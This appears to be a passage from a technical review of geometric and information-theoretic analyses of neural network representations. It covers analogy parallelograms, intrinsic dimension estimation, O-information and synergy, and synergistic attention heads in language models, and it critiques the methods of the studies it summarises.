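Four points can form a parallelogram, as in the familiar analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen". If $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ are the vectors for these words in order, the analogy predicts that $q-p\approx s-r$, so the same step leads from each male word to its female counterpart. The six distances between the points determine how far they are from a perfect parallelogram:

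$$\lVert (q-p)-(s-r)\rVert^2=d_{pq}^2+d_{rs}^2+d_{pr}^2+d_{qs}^2-d_{ps}^2-d_{qr}^2.$$

This measure is zero when the squared lengths of the four sides have the same sum as the squared lengths of the two diagonals. RSA and CKA pool all pairs of inputs, so they don't show whether any particular four points satisfy this condition.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for parallelograms and trapezoids among sparse autoencoder features for Gemma-2-2b, a small language model. In a trapezoid, the two difference vectors are parallel but differ in length. They calculated the difference between every pair of feature vectors and grouped similar differences. They expected each group to represent one relation, such as that between a country and its capital, but found mostly noise.

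They then examined the model's own early-layer activations, using word pairs with known relations. Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern should have formed a trapezoid but were far from doing so. This was largely because the first principal component mainly reflected word length, an irrelevant property, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words.

To remove such distractor directions, they used linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation between relations relative to the variation within them. The differences then formed tighter clusters, and the trapezoids and parallelograms became much clearer. The abstract describes these shapes as part of the structure of autoencoder features, but the examples shown in the paper come from the activations.

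The improvement is partly built into the method, because linear discriminant analysis chooses its directions using the relation labels. With thousands of coordinates and few word pairs, it could find directions that separate even arbitrary groups. Testing whether the same directions reveal parallelograms in new word pairs would show how much of the structure is real.

### Intrinsic dimension from neighbouring points

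Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within a cloud, however many coordinates the surrounding space has. It is 1 for a curve and 2 for a surface. It therefore distinguishes a line from a disc, which have the same Betti numbers, but not a line from a ring.

The TwoNN estimator uses three points at a time: a point and its two nearest neighbours. If $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ are the distances from point $i$ to these neighbours, the estimate for $n$ points is

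$$\hat k=\frac{n}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i},\qquad \mu_i=\frac{r_{i,2}}{r_{i,1}}.$$

The formula works because the number of points within distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^k$ in $k$ dimensions, so the distances from a point to its first and second nearest neighbours become more similar as $k$ increases. The median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The method assumes randomly scattered points. On an evenly spaced ring, every point has two equally close neighbours, so every ratio is 1 and the estimate is infinite.

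*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension rises from a moderate value in the first layer to a peak in the middle layers in all six language models tested. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024), layers with a higher intrinsic dimension tended to better predict human brain responses to language. This correlation is only weak evidence of a direct connection, because intrinsic dimension and prediction accuracy may both peak in the middle layers for separate reasons.

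*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) questions what the estimates measure. It finds that activations move farther apart from layer to layer and that, in early layers, the distances to near and more distant neighbours grow by similar amounts. The ratios of the larger distances to the smaller ones therefore shrink towards 1, which raises the estimate. If every point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, the estimate is 5.5. Adding 3 to both distances raises it to 20.5. A rise in the estimate may reflect a general spreading of the activations rather than a more complex arrangement of concepts.

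The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. A slightly noisy ring looks high-dimensional in small neighbourhoods and one-dimensional in larger ones. According to *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), GRIDE, a generalisation of TwoNN, is less sensitive to noise because it compares more distant neighbours. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) applies GRIDE at six scales, from 16 to 512, in every layer of Qwen3-8B, because a single scale can't separate local from global structure.

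### Three bits and a tetrahedron

Three units can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose that two units independently take the value 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that a third is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the other two is 1. The four possible states, 000, 011, 101 and 110, are equally likely. Every pair of units is therefore independent, although any two units together determine the third.

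O-information measures the balance between this kind of dependence, called synergy, and redundancy, which is information that several units share. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, define it for $n$ units as

$$\Omega=(n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(X_j)-H(X_{-j})\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits about a set of units, and $X_{-j}$ is all units except $j$. In the exclusive-or example, each unit has an entropy of 1 bit, any pair has 2 bits, and all three together also have 2 bits. Therefore $\Omega=2+3(1-2)=-1$ bit, and the negative sign means synergy dominates. If all three units were copies of the same bit, $\Omega$ would be $1+3(1-1)=+1$ bit.

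The distances between the four states do reveal the dependence. Any two states differ in exactly two units, so every distance is $\sqrt2$ and the states form a regular tetrahedron. Three independent bits would instead occupy all eight corners of a cube, with distances of 1, $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt3$. The correlations between units are zero in both cases.

A barcode also distinguishes the two clouds, with loops appearing only in the cube, where the units are independent. At threshold 1, the cube has 12 edges on eight points and no triangles, which gives five loops that last until $\sqrt2$. The tetrahedron, where the units are dependent, has no loops or voids at any threshold.

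For three units with a joint Gaussian distribution and correlations $a$, $b$ and $c$, O-information contains the same expression as the squared volume of three vectors:

$$\Omega=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+2abc-a^2-b^2-c^2}{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)(1-c^2)}.$$

For three Gaussian units, pairwise correlations of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 give an O-information $\Omega$ of +0.06 bits, and correlations of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.4 give −0.30 bits. As the correlations approach 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, any two units come closer to fully determining the third, and $\Omega$ decreases without limit. Pairwise correlations fully determine the dependence in a Gaussian distribution, so negative O-information doesn't by itself mean that there is dependence beyond those correlations.

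O-information also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating a Gaussian cloud onto its principal components makes its coordinates independent, which brings $\Omega$ to 0 without changing any distance. Synergy therefore depends on how a network divides information among its units, and not only on the shape of the cloud, which the distance matrix describes.

### When synergy arises and why models miss it

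Liardi and colleagues calculated O-information for randomly chosen distributions and found that synergy usually dominates in large systems. When all distributions over binary units are equally likely, average O-information eventually falls by about 0.28 bits with every unit added. It falls even faster for Gaussian units with random covariances, and redundancy dominated in fewer than one in 1,000 of the eight-unit Gaussian systems.

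Many common statistical models can't represent systems dominated by synergy. If each variable depends directly on at most one other, forming a tree, then O-information is never negative, so synergy never outweighs redundancy. In a chain, for example, O-information equals the sum of the information shared by each pair of variables two steps apart. Synergy can dominate when several independent causes converge on one effect, as in exclusive-or. Finding the best tree for a dataset is computationally easy, but learning which variables have several causes is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. Analysts therefore often choose trees, which favour redundancy.

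Models that allow all pairwise links also lose synergy. Liardi and colleagues generated data with higher-order structure and fitted models that match the averages and covariances but are otherwise as random as possible. O-information rose and a separate measure of total dependence fell, which suggests that the fitted models lost synergy rather than gained redundancy. The loss increased with the number of variables, even though the models reproduced the averages and covariances to within 1 per cent. For the exclusive-or, the fitted model is three independent bits, and $\Omega$ rises from −1 to 0.

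Searching directly for the groups of units that pairwise measures miss takes a lot of computation, because doubling the number of units multiplies the number of triples by about eight. Checking every triple may still miss dependence among larger groups. For example, suppose three bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a fourth is set so that the total number of ones is even. Any three of the four bits are independent, but all four together are not.

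These results concern random distributions and synthetic data, and training does not produce networks at random. Liardi and colleagues say it is unknown whether real systems are as strongly biased towards synergy. Redundancy could well dominate in a network that repeats the same information across many neurons.

### Dependence among three units and the mechanism behind it

Even clear evidence of synergy wouldn't show that three units interact directly. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, distinguishes the mechanism that drives a system from the statistics of its behaviour and from the variables chosen to describe it. Units that each respond to the same unobserved influence can show a three-way dependence without affecting one another. Purely pairwise interactions can also produce such a dependence when a system is out of equilibrium. Identifying the mechanism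 therefore requires further assumptions, sufficiently detailed measurements over time, or interventions.

The choice of variables matters for neural networks too. A small network can compute the exclusive-or of $x$ and $y$ in three steps:

$$s=x+y-1,\qquad h=\max(0,s),\qquad z=x+y-2h.$$

If a researcher records only the inputs $x$ and $y$ and the output $z$, no sum of separate effects of $x$ and $y$ can reproduce $z$. Once the network's intermediate values $s$ and $h$ are included, every step either adds separate contributions or transforms a single variable. Whether the mechanism counts as higher-order therefore depends on whether the description includes $s$ and $h$.

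Simulations can test whether statistical measures detect a known mechanism. In *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics*, Sánchez, Papamarkou and colleagues (2026) simulated networks in which the product of two nodes' activity influenced a third, and compared them with the same networks without that influence. Several information measures detected the three-way interaction when it was strong enough. They also distinguished it from one nonlinear pairwise mechanism, though this doesn't rule out other pairwise explanations. Identifying which nodes took part became harder as the number of candidate groups grew.

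Sánchez and colleagues describe earlier work in which Varley and colleagues linked synergy to enclosed voids in three-dimensional point clouds. On a hollow sphere, for example, two coordinates determine the third except for its sign. In brain recordings, Varley and colleagues found that stronger synergy went with more numerous and longer-lasting voids. However, the exclusive-or has synergy but no void, and the mechanism can't be inferred from agreement between two statistical descriptions.

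### Synergy between attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They recorded the length of every attention head's output vector at each token as the models wrote 100-token answers to prompts on topics from grammar to emotional understanding. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information the heads' current activity carried about their activity at the next token, and how much of that information was redundant and how much was synergistic. They ranked the heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, and scored each head by the difference between its two ranks.

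Attention heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, which are alternative blocks the model selects from for each token, showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) analyzes heads only in pairs, explaining that a full decomposition over all units is intractable. The analysis also reduces each head's output vector to its length, which discards the direction, where most of the content is.

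Another difficulty is the study's definition of redundancy, which determines the synergy. For two unrelated bits and a target that records both, it assigns 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, even though each bit provides information only about itself. If its extension to activity over time behaves similarly, heads with steady but unrelated activity could score as synergistic. Shifting each head's recording by a random amount of time, as Gardner and colleagues did with grid cells, would test this.

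Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also disabled heads in order of synergy, which changed the predicted next tokens more than disabling them in random order. The same held for DeepSeek's experts. They then added noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on the MATH competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic heads and least when it affected the most redundant ones.

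These experiments show that the high-scoring heads matter, but disabling a head removes everything it does, not just the information it carries jointly with another head. A more specific test would replace one head's output with its output from a different prompt, which would preserve its typical activity but disrupt its coordination with the other heads.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, with five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, training the most synergistic half improved accuracy by about 1.4 standard deviations more than training a random half, and about 5 standard deviations more than training the most redundant half. With supervised training, the choice of heads made no significant difference. They suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which depends on synergy, while supervised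 training encourages memorisation, but they tested fine-tuning on only one model.

Layer depth could explain both the ablation and the fine-tuning results. Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so comparing them with redundant or random heads also compares middle layers with the rest of the model. Choosing the comparison heads from the same layers would show whether synergy predicts a head's importance better than its depth does.
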